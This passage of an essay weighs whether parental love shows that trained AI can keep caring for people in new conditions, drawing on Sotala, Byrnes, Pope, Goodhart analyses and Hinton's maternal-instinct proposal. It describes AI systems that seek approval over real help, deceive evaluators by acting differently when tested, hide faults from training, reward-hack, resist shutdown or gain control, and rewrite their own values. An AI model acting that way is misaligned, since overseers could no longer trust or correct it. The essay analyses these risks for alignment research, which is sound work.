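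A commenter who accepts most of Sotala's biology objects that the moths' colours were not arbitrary. When a breeder picks a colour, that choice determines which moths are fit. In the wild, the favoured colour is whichever one helps moths survive, and it changes with the soot. Survival and reproduction stayed constant, so the commenter considers them a more plausible target. The commenter compares this with AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. A tactic may win games early in training and lose them later because opponents have learned to counter it, but training rewards winning throughout.

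Another of the essay's commenters argues that both descriptions are correct. Animals in a cold place evolve long fur, and if they move somewhere warm they evolve short fur. One can describe this as selection for long fur followed by selection for short fur, or as selection throughout for "long fur if it is cold, otherwise short fur". Selection cannot favour one description over the other when both lead to the same behaviour.

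This is a serious problem for Sotala's optimism, because "care for your offspring" is also only one description of what selection favoured. "Care for the infant you have lived with for months" and "care for a newborn if there is enough food and help" fit the ancestral record about as well. The Ayoreo mothers who buried newborns and the adoptive parents who spend heavily on an unrelated child fit these alternatives better.

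AI developers face the same ambiguity. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a system that learns from people's approval. Its training fits "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes people say you are being helpful" equally well. A commenter defending Sotala mentions a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When researchers moved the cheese, the mouse kept going to the corner. The mouse was consistent if judged by the behaviour that training had reinforced, but it was no use to anyone who wanted it to find cheese.

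### How much drift is enough to worry about?

In the discussion that followed, Sotala separated two arguments that he thought people were conflating. In the weak argument, the purpose for which a process produced a behaviour does not control the behaviour afterwards. Just as people have sex while using contraception, an AI may keep doing what it learned when this no longer serves its makers. Its behaviour could drift from the intended goal by some unknown amount. In the strong argument, the human case shows that the drift will be catastrophic, so large that the original goal becomes practically unrecognisable. Sotala accepts the weak argument. He rejects the strong one because people still have much the same desires as their ancestors, though the balance among them has shifted.

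The commenter who had raised AlphaGo replied that the weak argument is the whole argument, and that it is enough for a sharp left turn without any new drive appearing. If an AI wants something useless to people and pleases them only because they would otherwise switch it off, the same desire leads it to stop pleasing them once they can't switch it off.

The commenter also distinguished drives by how closely they specify behaviour. A drive to blink specifies it almost completely. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do, so new knowledge can change their behaviour abruptly. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people with the same motives eventually built laboratories, organised international campaigns and eradicated smallpox.

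Sotala thinks this example supports his view. If we told people in the distant past about a magic that destroyed diseases forever, they would understand why anyone wanted it, and some would cheer. We can still understand the motives of Homer's characters. An AI whose behaviour changed only in this way would mostly please its makers.

Sotala is right about smallpox, but his comparison assumes the AI started with the intended motives. An ancient listener would approve of the campaign against smallpox because she too hated disease. If developers wanted a system to help people and it learned to seek approval instead, they don't share its motive and may be appalled at where it leads.

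Still, the weak argument supports less than Yudkowsky and Soares conclude. Drift of an unknown size is a good reason for developers to worry and to test their systems in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't make catastrophe likely. That conclusion needs a further claim, which Soares makes in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) and admits is more controversial. He argues that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include gene spread. Human history can't settle whether he is right, because that depends on the AI's other objectives and how much power it has.

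### The infertile child

*Thoughts about OOD alignment* measures success by the child's welfare. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or outside the conditions of training.) The mother stands for the AI and the child for the people in its care. Modern mothers have access to unlimited food, drugs and virtual-reality headsets, but they do not feed their children to death, give them heroin or leave them in front of a beautiful simulated world. A baby can hardly interpret what its mother does, let alone control her.

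One commenter called this a mistake, arguing that we think motherly love generalises well only because we share it. By selection's criterion it is a clumsy mechanism, because if a child lost its gonads at the age of two, selection would favour a mother who stopped devoting resources to that child and had another. Aliens who ate babies might likewise praise evolution for aligning them so robustly with eating babies.

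The example is sound apart from a small error in the biology. An infertile child can still help raise its siblings, who carry many of the mother's genes, so selection would favour less care for that child but not necessarily none. Real parents don't behave as selection would favour. They agree to cancer treatment that may leave a child infertile, and there is no sign that they generally love the child less afterwards.

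The essay's author replied that the aliens' taste for babies suits only the aliens, whereas a mother's love makes things go well for someone else. The author also suggested that selection produced such mothers because an animal that cares for its babies no matter what is probably much simpler to produce than one that first judges whether they will be fertile. Another commenter pointed out that a mother who went on caring for the infertile child would be misaligned with selection but well aligned with the child. The original critic conceded having misunderstood the essay, which was about mothers' alignment with their children.

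The critic gave up only part of the objection, and still argued that developers who scored AI "mothers" on how well they raised simulated children would get systems with clumsy strategies for increasing the score, which might include exploiting flaws in the simulated child's programming. The word "love" can hide this danger. Mothers want many things besides their children's good, and an observer needs an abstract idea of love to pick out which desires belong to it. That idea makes love seem like one simple thing that training might find all at once.

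An infertile child is safe with its mother because she cares about the child and did not acquire natural selection's criterion, reproductive success. Human developers would be in the position of both selection and the child, since they would train the AI and then depend on it. They would want the AI to adopt their training score as its goal if the score matched human welfare perfectly, but if the score was slightly wrong, they would want the AI to care about people and ignore the score wherever the two conflicted, as the mother does. Her case shows that a process that selects for something else can produce lasting care for someone weaker, but not that whoever runs such a process can choose who receives the care.

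The child's welfare is also hard to define. A commenter notes that mothers and children often want drastically different things. A mother usually knows better than her child about bedtime and vaccinations, but she may not know better than her grown daughter whom the daughter should marry. People who hoped for parental care from an AI would have to decide in which disagreements it was entitled to get its way.

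### Sub-goals and social status

Dynomight divides the problem in two, asking how well selection broke reproduction down into simpler sub-goals, and then how firmly people pursue those sub-goals today. The list of sub-goals comes from a 2010 model in psychology that relates human goals to reproduction. A score of 10 means that people pursue the goal as strongly as they did in the evolutionary past:

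| Sub-goal | Dynomight's score |
|---|---|
| Immediate physical needs | 9.5 |
| Avoiding violence and accidents | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
| Status and esteem | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |
| Average | 8.2 |

These scores are guesses, since nobody knows how badly people wanted friends 50,000 years ago, and the reasoning behind them is more useful than the numbers. Physical needs lose half a point because many people eat badly. Friendship scores low because most adults could make more friends with moderate effort but turn to television and other substitutes instead.

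On this account, people are fairly well aligned with the sub-goals, and the main failure was in the sub-goals, because pursuing them no longer leads people to have as many descendants as possible. For example, none of the listed sub-goals would lead a man to donate to a sperm bank, although doing so could give him more descendants.

Dynomight accepts the objection that selection never favoured sub-goals for their own sake. A gene that makes people enjoy having others laugh at their jokes won't spread unless it also leads to more offspring. The evidence is therefore stronger when a sub-goal survives than when it fades. A sub-goal that people have lost interest in may never have mattered much to reproduction. But if they still pursue it firmly, selection produced a lasting motive without selecting for it directly, and Dynomight infers that a process that did select for it directly would have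 done at least as well.

Status gets the highest score, and Dynomight credits the point to Eli Tyre, a writer on AI risk. Tyre concluded that selection can sometimes make an abstract concept into a long-term goal that people use their whole intelligence to pursue. This was a reply to the claim that selection could only have given people simple proxies, close to what the senses detect. Male sexual preferences fit that claim, since a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't find her less attractive. But the signs of status vary between cultures and keep changing. People plan for years to gain status, and they seek it even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face.

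After many objections, Tyre called his original post badly written and restated its point more narrowly. His narrower claim was that selection failed to align humans with inclusive fitness, and that the example of status shows only that one popular explanation of this failure is wrong or incomplete, not that alignment is easy.

Even the narrower claim is open to doubt. Byrnes imagines a boy who wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and dreams at dinner of being a film star. An observer can call both desires status-seeking, but the boy need not have any concept that connects them. He may just enjoy believing that people like him, which genes could build in much more easily than a concept of status. Others objected that people also put great effort into levelling up video-game characters or following a pop star, with little real-world benefit. Whether these count as misdirected or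 successful status-seeking depends on how loosely one uses the term.

### Drawing the target around the arrow

TekhneMakre accuses Cannell of choosing the target after seeing where the arrow landed. If someone can run a huge search, pick out an extreme result and then declare that the search was for that result all along, misalignment is impossible by definition.

Dynomight raises the same worry about sub-goals, and so counts only lasting ones that had a strong connection with reproduction in the past. It is more convincing to count avoiding starvation as a success than watching short videos on phones, because people who starved in the ancestral environment left fewer descendants. People today watch short videos very reliably, but that doesn't show that selection succeeded in aligning them with short videos.

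A stricter test of a standard is whether someone who knew all about ancestral conditions, and nothing about modern life, could have named it as the target. A gene's share of the gene pool passes easily, because evolutionary theory supplies it without reference to what people do now. People also do worst by this standard. The total number of humans does poorly on this test, because selection within a species often fails to raise the total and sometimes lowers it. Grace's standard of existence is looser still, since almost anything that lasts would meet it.

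Care for children broadly passes this test. Human babies die without years of attention, so a biologist could have predicted that parents would provide it. The exact description of whom parents care for is less certain to pass, because a writer who already knows where care has persisted can choose "the children one has taken on" over "one's offspring". Among the sub-goals, avoiding starvation passes, but status is doubtful because people tend to use "status" for whatever others turn out to compete for.

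The child's welfare avoids the charge of being a standard chosen to fit the result in another way. It comes from what people would want of a powerful AI, so nobody had to look at parents to choose it. But writers picked parental love out of dozens of evolved motivations partly because it had held up so well. The taste for sugar turned out much worse, so parental love can show that a motivation may transfer to a new environment, but not how often this happens.

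| Standard | Verdict on humans | What it would imply for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of humans, or humanity's survival | Success so far | Many AI systems together might turn out well even if some go wrong, but a single dominant system would lack that protection |
| Each gene's share of the gene pool | Failure, since people pass up easy ways to raise it | Training a system on a score doesn't make it want the score |
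| The trait selection favoured | Success, if the trait is care for a child one has taken on | What training reinforces may last, so find out which description of it the system has learned |
| The child's welfare | Mostly success | Lasting care for someone weaker is possible, but the developer has to direct it at people |
| Sub-goals | Mostly success, on invented scores | Choose goals that will still add up to the intended result when conditions change |

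## Would parental love survive much more powerful technology?

Someone who counts parental love as a success so far may still doubt that it will last. Yudkowsky and Soares expect human desires and genetic fitness to diverge further as technology creates new ways to satisfy those desires. Technology might break the link between parents' love and their genes, or between that love and the good of an actual child. The best-known thought experiments are about the link to genes.

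### Children without DNA

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The person becomes immune to every illness and stays healthy for much longer, without harmful side effects or a change in personality. Yudkowsky and Soares think many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and that although some would hold out at first, nearly everyone would use it once it was cheap and reliable. They conclude that people love their children and families and don't care about DNA.

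Soares posed a more radical version in 2022. He asked whether parents would protest if their children were going to move to silicon, living on as minds run on computer hardware. He expects parents would still love them. He also imagined an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone whose real goal was fitness would welcome this, but most people would be appalled.

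These are guesses about choices nobody has faced. The guess about DNA seems safe, since parents already accept gene therapies that alter some of a sick child's DNA. The guess about silicon seems less safe, because a parent might doubt that the mind in the computer was still their child. But that parent would be worrying about whether the child had survived, and the missing genome would matter only to the extent that it affected that.

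In both stories the parents still love their child, and they agree because of that love. The stories are alarming only if people are in the position of the DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that an AI might care about kindness only in the way people care about genetic fitness, and would eventually invent a way to get what it wants without kindness, as the parents get what they want without passing on their DNA. The same stories would be reassuring if people were in the position of the child, because the parents' love for the child survives.

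### Traits and molecules

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from January 2026, objects that the DNA example misunderstands fitness. The word "gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, and natural selection works on units of heredity. Making DNA takes little energy, so an animal could easily carry several spare copies of its genome in every cell. If fitness were a count of DNA molecules, these copies would raise it enormously, and animals would be full of spare DNA. But animals rarely make more DNA than they need, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei. Selection spreads inherited traits, whatever substance encodes them. On this view, parents who want their children to take after them already want to spread their genes in the hereditary sense.

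What the example shows depends on what the treated children would pass on, which it doesn't specify. If the new machinery carried all the family's inherited traits and copied them into the next generation, the treatment would not reduce anyone's fitness, and better health might raise it. If it replaced those traits with a standard set, so that the grandchildren took after nobody in the family, accepting it would sacrifice fitness. Some parents might then refuse, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people may care about passing on some of their traits. As they tell it, the example shows only that parents don't care about a particular molecule, which makes no difference to selection either.

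The essay also claims that most people do want to spread their genes, because they want the future to contain many people like themselves. This is much less convincing. A sperm donor's biological children inherit his traits, yet clinics have to pay donors. And people can want humanity to continue without wanting their own traits to become more common.

One commenter accepted the point about molecules but said that people have far fewer babies than they could. The essay's author answered that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left people less time for the communities and industries that let the population grow. The commenter doubted that anyone could define such a trade-off, let alone measure it. Sperm donation is therefore better evidence than the DNA treatment, and it doesn't depend on a prediction.

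### What happens to proxies at the extremes

Soares has a general reason to expect more drift. The best option by any standard is often an extreme one, and two standards that rank ordinary options similarly may rank extreme ones differently. *Why the tails come apart* (2014) illustrates this with basketball. Height helps, but many thousands of American men who don't play professionally are taller than the average professional, because agility and coordination matter too. Extremely tall men are so few that probably none of them is also exceptionally agile, whereas the much larger number of merely very tall men will include some who are.

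A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose parents choose among options for their family, such as places to live, ways of raising a child and medical treatments. Each option has one score for how well it satisfies their care for the child and another for how much it adds to their fitness. Both scores are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9. More powerful technology gives parents more options.

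If we measure both scores in standard deviations above the average, an option's expected fitness is 0.9 times its care score. The best of ten random draws averages 1.54, according to a University of Washington table, and the best of a million averages about 4.87, according to the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

| Number of options | Fitness if parents choose by fitness | Fitness if parents choose by care | Loss |
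|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 4.38 | 0.49 |

The loss grows in absolute terms but remains a tenth of what the parents could have had. Parents with a million options have about three times as much fitness as parents with ten, although they never aim for it. Gwern makes the same point about people in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Those who are best at one thing are rarely the best at a related thing, but they are still well above average at it.

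Manheim and Garrabrant call this loss *regressional* in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) and consider it unavoidable with any imperfect measure. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) In this model, though, the loss never becomes catastrophic, however many options there are.

That result depends on the bell curves. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) treats a proxy score as the true value, meaning what we actually want, plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves, extreme values are so rare that the highest scores usually combine a fairly large true value with a fairly large error. But if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare, and the true value does not, the highest scores come almost entirely from error. Choosing more selectively then helps at first, but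 eventually the expected true value falls back to what choosing at random would give.

So the whole benefit can disappear even though the relation between proxy and goal has not changed. If the errors are independent, the result is still no worse on average than a random choice. A random choice might be tolerable for a family choosing where to live, but it could be fatal if a powerful AI were choosing among ways to rearrange the world, since most arrangements of matter contain no people.

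Selecting on a proxy does worse than chance only if the relation between the proxy and the goal breaks down in new conditions. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *extremal* Goodhart and give the example of wind speed, which changes with height differently near the ground than higher up. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that this is the usual worry and that independent errors are unrealistic. For example, smiling human faces normally indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with many more lifelike dummies than humans.

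Several human examples are breaks of this kind, including contraception, which removed the link between sex and births, and sperm donation. Sperm banks offer every man they accept as a donor an option that engages parental care no more than average but is as good for fitness as the best in a million. In the model, fitness among options with an average care score has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. Such an option would be 11 of these standard deviations above the expected fitness, so chance would essentially never produce one.

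The link between parental love itself and fitness has also changed. In Uppsala, small families helped children succeed but left fewer descendants. The DNA treatment belongs with these examples only if it eliminates inherited traits.

In all of these cases, care no longer serves reproductive fitness, but none shows parents' care failing to serve the good of the child they care for. That would require technology that gives people the feelings of parenthood without a child.

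### Ev and her surprising humans

Steven Byrnes considers this sort of possibility in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, using a story about a demigod called Ev. He prefers a story with a designer to one about natural selection because AI programmers will also design a learning system and choose what it finds rewarding. In his analogy, training an AI corresponds to what a person learns in a lifetime.

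Ev, an imagined designer working 100,000 years ago, wants each human to be about as genetically fit as possible. She gives people brains that learn, then adds drives, such as pain so that they avoid injury and a taste for sugar so that they eat fruit. She tests the design on a few groups in Africa, adjusts it, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, the drives still work, and people like sweet food, sex and company. But some care intensely about the position of Jupiter, others take drugs to change the hunger or attention she gave them, and people explore imaginary landscapes in video games.

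Byrnes thinks there is no answer to whether Ev is pleased, because several different goals would have led her to design the same ancient humans. If people replaced their DNA with something more resistant to cancer, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on whether she had wanted fitness in any genetic material or in DNA specifically. Byrnes concludes that she would be surprised, and that AI programmers may be surprised in the same way. Unlike Ev, though, programmers can keep observing their AIs after building them.

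Byrnes argues that the things that surprised Ev, including ice cream, video games, social media, puppies and fentanyl, stimulate innate drives more directly than the things those drives evolved for. He calls this *reward hacking*, getting a reward without doing what the reward was there to encourage. AI systems do something similar when they score well in training without doing the intended task. Individuals often resist such rewards. Byrnes, for example, doesn't want to take cocaine, although he knows it would feel good. But he thinks that cultures tend to drift towards these rewards, given enough time and technology.

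The drives behind love and friendship have so far been hard to satisfy artificially, and people's deepest values still centre on other people. Byrnes worries that virtual friends could change this. Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, had claimed to be handling 20,000 queries a second when he wrote, and he expected later versions to have charming faces and voices. If technology can draw human affection away from humans, it might also draw away the affection of an AI with human-like social instincts.

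### Do people accept substitutes?

A reader of Dynomight's essay on human alignment offers a more hopeful view. Most people would happily eat sweets with no calories, and they accept sex without reproduction. But they would feel that it was deeply wrong to take a pill that gave them the joys of parenthood without a child, to raise a fake child, or to have AI friends. Humans resist substitutes well by comparison with some birds, which abandon their own eggs to sit on enormous artificial ones. The reader suggests that people evolved a general aversion to artificial substitutes for the things that matter most.

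Parents' refusal has a simpler explanation. A mother judges the pill by what she wants now. She wants her daughter to be well, and the pill doesn't help with that. She doesn't need a special aversion to substitutes to refuse it, just as Byrnes doesn't need one to avoid cocaine. But this only protects people who already love someone. A person with no child wouldn't betray anyone in particular by taking the pill, and someone who grew up with good substitutes might never come to want the original. So parents could love their existing children as much as ever while fewer people came to feel parental love.

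This makes the behaviour of young people more informative than adults' intuitions, and the reader's intuition about AI friends is already doubtful. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of nearly 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (Infobae, 2026) adds that half of those who used AI every day used it as a companion, and that a Gallup researcher would not be surprised if the practice became more common over the next five years.

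However, most of these young people do not seem to have given up human friends. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship. According to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, only 4 per cent had digital friendships with other people but no friend they mainly saw in person. In most countries, the most common rating for an AI companion was medium. People generally preferred humans in other surveys too. ScienceAlert's *Almost 75% of American Teens Have Used AI Companions, Study Finds* reports that two thirds of American teenagers found talking to AI less satisfying than talking to people. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 31 per cent of American adults who used AI socially considered it a friend, but 59 per cent would rather talk to friends or family.

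People can prefer the real thing and still use the substitute. BACP's *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health* found that 31 per cent of British 16- to 24-year-olds had used AI instead of talking to a friend. The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* describes an American survey that identified a group who take their troubles to AI because they feel they can't take them to the people around them. One 24-year-old man said he had gone back to AI after noticing that people were tired of hearing him complain about the same thing. He wanted a friend who would not get tired of him rather than a more exciting one.

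AI companionship may not be a very good substitute for human company. In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a companion had about 70 per cent higher odds of reporting a high level of loneliness, after adjusting for other factors. This could mean that lonely people turn to AI or that AI makes them lonelier. A single survey cannot establish which, and most of the countries' samples were not random. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study that followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that talking to chatbots did not make them less lonely. But people can still spend a lot of time on a poor substitute. Six in ten of Gallup's respondents often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely, and those who did found it about as helpful as others found seeing someone in person.

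Overall, this evidence supports a weak version of Byrnes's worry. Many young people accept artificial companions, mostly in addition to human company but sometimes in place of it. The technology is only a few years old, so the surveys can't show what people who grow up with much better companions will prefer. The surveys are also about friends, who are easier to replace than children. Friends can drift apart without anyone being to blame, but a baby could die if its parents lose interest, so other adults will usually step in. Technology seems more likely to reduce the number of people who become parents than to make parents abandon the children they have.

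An AI that cared for people as parents care for children would face a stronger version of this temptation, because it could make the substitutes itself. It might be able to create simulated people who were happier, more grateful and easier to look after than real ones. If it loved particular living people, it would have the mother's reason for refusing the pill, since the simulations would do nothing for those people. But an AI that had learned only to enjoy having happy people around would lack that reason, and simulations would give it what it wanted with less trouble.

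## Could AI training produce something like parental love?

An AI would have to be trained to love particular living people, and parental love is an encouraging precedent only if AI training resembles the process that produced it. That process might be natural selection or the learning each parent does in a lifetime, and what developers can learn from the human example depends on which it is.

### Selection as training, or a lifetime as training

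Yudkowsky and Soares compare natural selection to AI training, and a human being to the trained system. Steven Byrnes prefers to compare training to what one person learns between birth and adulthood. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he likens the genome to the code a programmer writes to train a system to play Pac-Man. The code sets up a learner and specifies what earns a reward, and the system then learns by playing.

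| Human case | Selection as training | A lifetime as training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training run | At most, an automatic search for good settings |
| The genome | The trained network | The code that sets up the run |
| A lifetime's learning | What the system learns in use | The training run |
| An adult's way of thinking | The system in use | The trained network |

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also rejects the first comparison. For most of the past, each generation lost nearly everything it had learned when it died, while selection made one small change to the genes. Even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. Once culture let people pass on as little as a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. Pope thinks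 this explains the sudden leap in human abilities. AI developers don't delete a trained system after every small adjustment to its code, so he sees no reason to expect the same leap from AI.

Pope's point about goals matters more for parental love. Everyone alive today has learned in modern conditions from birth, so Pope regards ancient and modern people as separate training runs. If he is right, contraception isn't an example of a trained system failing in new conditions, nor is parental love an example of one holding up. Parental love instead shows that much the same inborn rewards still lead people to love their children, even when people grow up in very different conditions. Similarly, a developer might repeat a training method on new data and get a similar disposition. That would be encouraging evidence about the method, but it wouldn't show how one finished system will behave in conditions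 it has never encountered.

Changes within a single life are better evidence about that. A mother still loves her son when he is forty and lives abroad, and students who had moved away to university still endured more pain for a brother than for a friend. These cases suggest that motivations carry over to new environments, though the changes are much smaller than the move from foraging to city life, and people go on learning from their relatives throughout. Pope says only that lifetime learning is a more informative guide to AI than evolution, which he considers a very low bar.

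Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor match for AI training but finds this less reassuring than Pope does. Pope's explanation covers how people pass on ideas, but progress also requires people to tell good ideas from bad ones and build on the good ones. Byrnes points out that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AI systems that could do this in every field would keep creating new options for themselves, and their motivations would have to survive each change.

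Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly if AI systems did AI research or sought out their own training data. AI systems have begun to do AI research. news.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports on an October 2026 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. Hinton said that AI systems were already writing Anthropic's code and designing AI chips, and called this only the start of AI improving itself.

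### Where developers are better placed than selection, and where they aren't

Genes can tie reward only to rough signs of a child, such as a cry, and not to the concept of a child. AI training adjusts the network's internal numbers directly, and its examples can describe a person's welfare in words, so a developer can aim much closer to the intended goal than natural selection could. But training responds only to what the system does, so it can't favour being helpful over seeming helpful if both earn the same score.

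*Thoughts about OOD alignment* notes that natural selection could try many brain designs, whereas developers usually fix a network's design and train only the numbers inside it. If lasting care needs a special design, ordinary training may never find that design. Developers have tried automatic searches over designs, but Pope says that a single large training run is a better use of the same computing power. That finding is about capability, however, and a design that makes systems more capable won't necessarily make them more caring.

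A second advantage for developers is human writing. A newborn baby doesn't know what a child is or needs, whereas a language model has read countless descriptions of people caring for one another before anyone starts to train its conduct. Training can therefore probably draw on the relevant concepts. But text also describes cruelty, and Hinton objects to training AI on everything at once. According to news.at, he said this lets a system take on many personalities, including a psychopath's, and that correcting it afterwards with human feedback is like painting over a rusty car. He wants developers to teach good behaviour first, from selected texts, and to show a system bad behaviour only when it can recognise it as bad.

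Pope is less worried about mixed data. Developers already train on widely varied internet text, and he argues that if any one part of it were likely to ruin their alignment methods, those methods wouldn't work on current models. He worries more about models that learn from other models' output, since small effects could build up over several rounds. Choosing wholesome texts might not prevent this. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, cites experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which one model picked up another's traits from number sequences that contained no reference to those traits, though this happened only when the two models were closely matched.

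Developers can also test a system before release and monitor it afterwards. Byrnes favours testing but doubts that it can make us very confident about a system that keeps learning. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet he has very little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. He thinks supervision during use could make a bigger difference. In his story, the designer Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, but developers don't have to leave an AI alone for that long. However, people may not be able to keep up with a system that works much faster than they do.

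Another weakness of tests is that AI systems may notice when they are being tested and behave differently. Hinton fears this, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), and calls it the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. Natural selection avoided this problem with mothers because the baby had to survive, and pretending to care for it was not enough.

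The timing of training matters for the same reason. Human genes changed little while culture was making people powerful, so selection had almost no chance to correct people's motivations. Developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable, and can correct a bad motivation at each stage. Pope expects existing methods of correction to keep working. In 2023 he listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent improvements in AI capabilities, and predicted that none of the improvements would make any of the techniques much less effective. He suggested testing this by picking one item from each list at random, applying both, and measuring whether the alignment technique works as well as it did without the improvement.

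However, those were mostly improvements in efficiency and scale. They don't show what happens when a system understands its own training well enough to behave as the trainers want until it no longer has to. Continued training is a great advantage while a system's faults are visible in its behavior, but once the system can hide them, training may reward it for hiding them well.

### Hinton's proposal

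At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton made the best-known proposal for giving AI something like parental love. He said developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI systems, so that the systems care about people even when they no longer have to obey them. According to Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton argued that any capable AI agent will try to stay alive and gain more control, because both help with almost any other goal. He also argued that people will not be able to keep such systems submissive once the systems are much smarter than they are. He said he didn't know how to build in these instincts technically.

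Geoffrey Hinton says a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports his further claim that most AIs with a maternal instinct would choose to keep it because they would want people to live.

Hinton has often repeated the idea since, but he has said more about the aim than the method. Asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really", according to Balogh. Zhao (2025) describes an interview in which Hinton said the heads of large technology companies would probably resist the idea because they assume people must stay in charge. In Toronto the following spring, he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. In Vienna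 in October 2026, he asked for as much effort on making AI kind as on making it intelligent. He also suggested that countries could share techniques for making AI kind without revealing how their most intelligent systems work.

Hinton has also made his argument about self-modification clearer. A powerful AI might be able to rewrite its own code, and could then delete its care for people. Hinton told an audience in Tenerife that a mother whose baby is crying may long for sleep, but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that makes her get up, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is a good argument, since anyone who cares about something has a reason to keep caring about it. The same reasoning explains why a parent would refuse a pill that offered the joys of parenthood without a child.

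But Hinton's argument applies to every goal, including bad ones. An AI that cared about people's approval instead of their welfare would have the same reason to protect that goal from its developers. The argument is a reason to think that care would last once an AI had it, but it also makes it more important to get the care right before the AI can defend it.

### What the critics say

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and a friend of Hinton's, told CNN that a mother and baby were the wrong way to frame the relationship. Egan reports that she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and that she said nobody should have to give up their dignity to a tool. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim head of OpenAI and now runs an alignment company, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than instil human values in it. Neither reply addresses Hinton's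 premise that AI will be far more powerful than people. A collaboration would still depend on the AI wanting it to continue.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said he agreed. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes him as calling Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own, "objective-driven AI". He would build AI systems that can only take actions that advance objectives set by people, within certain guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, alongside many simpler ones, such as not running people over. LeCun compares these guardrails to animal instincts.

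Hinton and LeCun agree less than they seem to. Hinton wants maternal instincts only because he thinks submission will fail. LeCun's two guardrails, submission and empathy, can also conflict, for example when someone orders an AI to do something that will hurt them. The AI would be closer to the mother Hinton has in mind if empathy took priority, and otherwise it would be a servant. LeCun also assumes that developers know how to write empathy down as an objective, which Hinton says nobody has worked out. Byrnes thinks some of the drives LeCun has proposed would plainly make an AI callous and power-seeking.

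Another objection concerns the biology. Harrison Dupré argues in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that there may be no maternal instinct to copy, since many women feel no immediate bond with their babies and research suggests that the bond is often learned over time. This is right about human mothers, whose attachment grows over months of contact, but it barely weakens the proposal. Developers are better at making systems learn than at writing instincts by hand, so an attachment that parents partly learn is a more promising model than one that is complete at birth. The objection does rule out simply finding the part of the brain that produces love and copying it.

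The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that computers could have such instincts. According to TechCentral.ie's summary of his view, in people they depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. Hormones do matter in mothers, but much of their effect is to make some brain cells respond more strongly to babies, and an artificial network can also become more responsive to one thing than another. Whether an AI would feel anything is a separate question, because people would be safe with an AI that reliably acted for their good even if it felt nothing.

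A comment on *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* raises the more practical problem that instincts are easy to exploit. A cuckoo chick gets a warbler to feed it, and puppies attract some of the care that evolved for babies. If an AI's care depended on a few cues, a person or another AI could learn to imitate them. The AI could also misdirect its care, without anyone intending it, by searching for easier ways to satisfy its instincts.

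### Breeding mothers

*Thoughts about OOD alignment* suggests that developers could obtain maternal care without knowing how to specify it by copying the selection that produced it. They would create many AI agents and give each one a simulated child that dies if neglected. The child might be a limited and slightly altered version of the agent, and would become less limited over time. Developers would keep the agents whose children lived longest, vary them, and repeat the process.

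The essay doesn't present this as a complete solution. The plan is to compare the successful mothers with ordinary agents selected for their own survival, find out how they differ internally, and see how far conditions can change before the mothers' care breaks down. Even a partial success could help researchers recognise care in a network.

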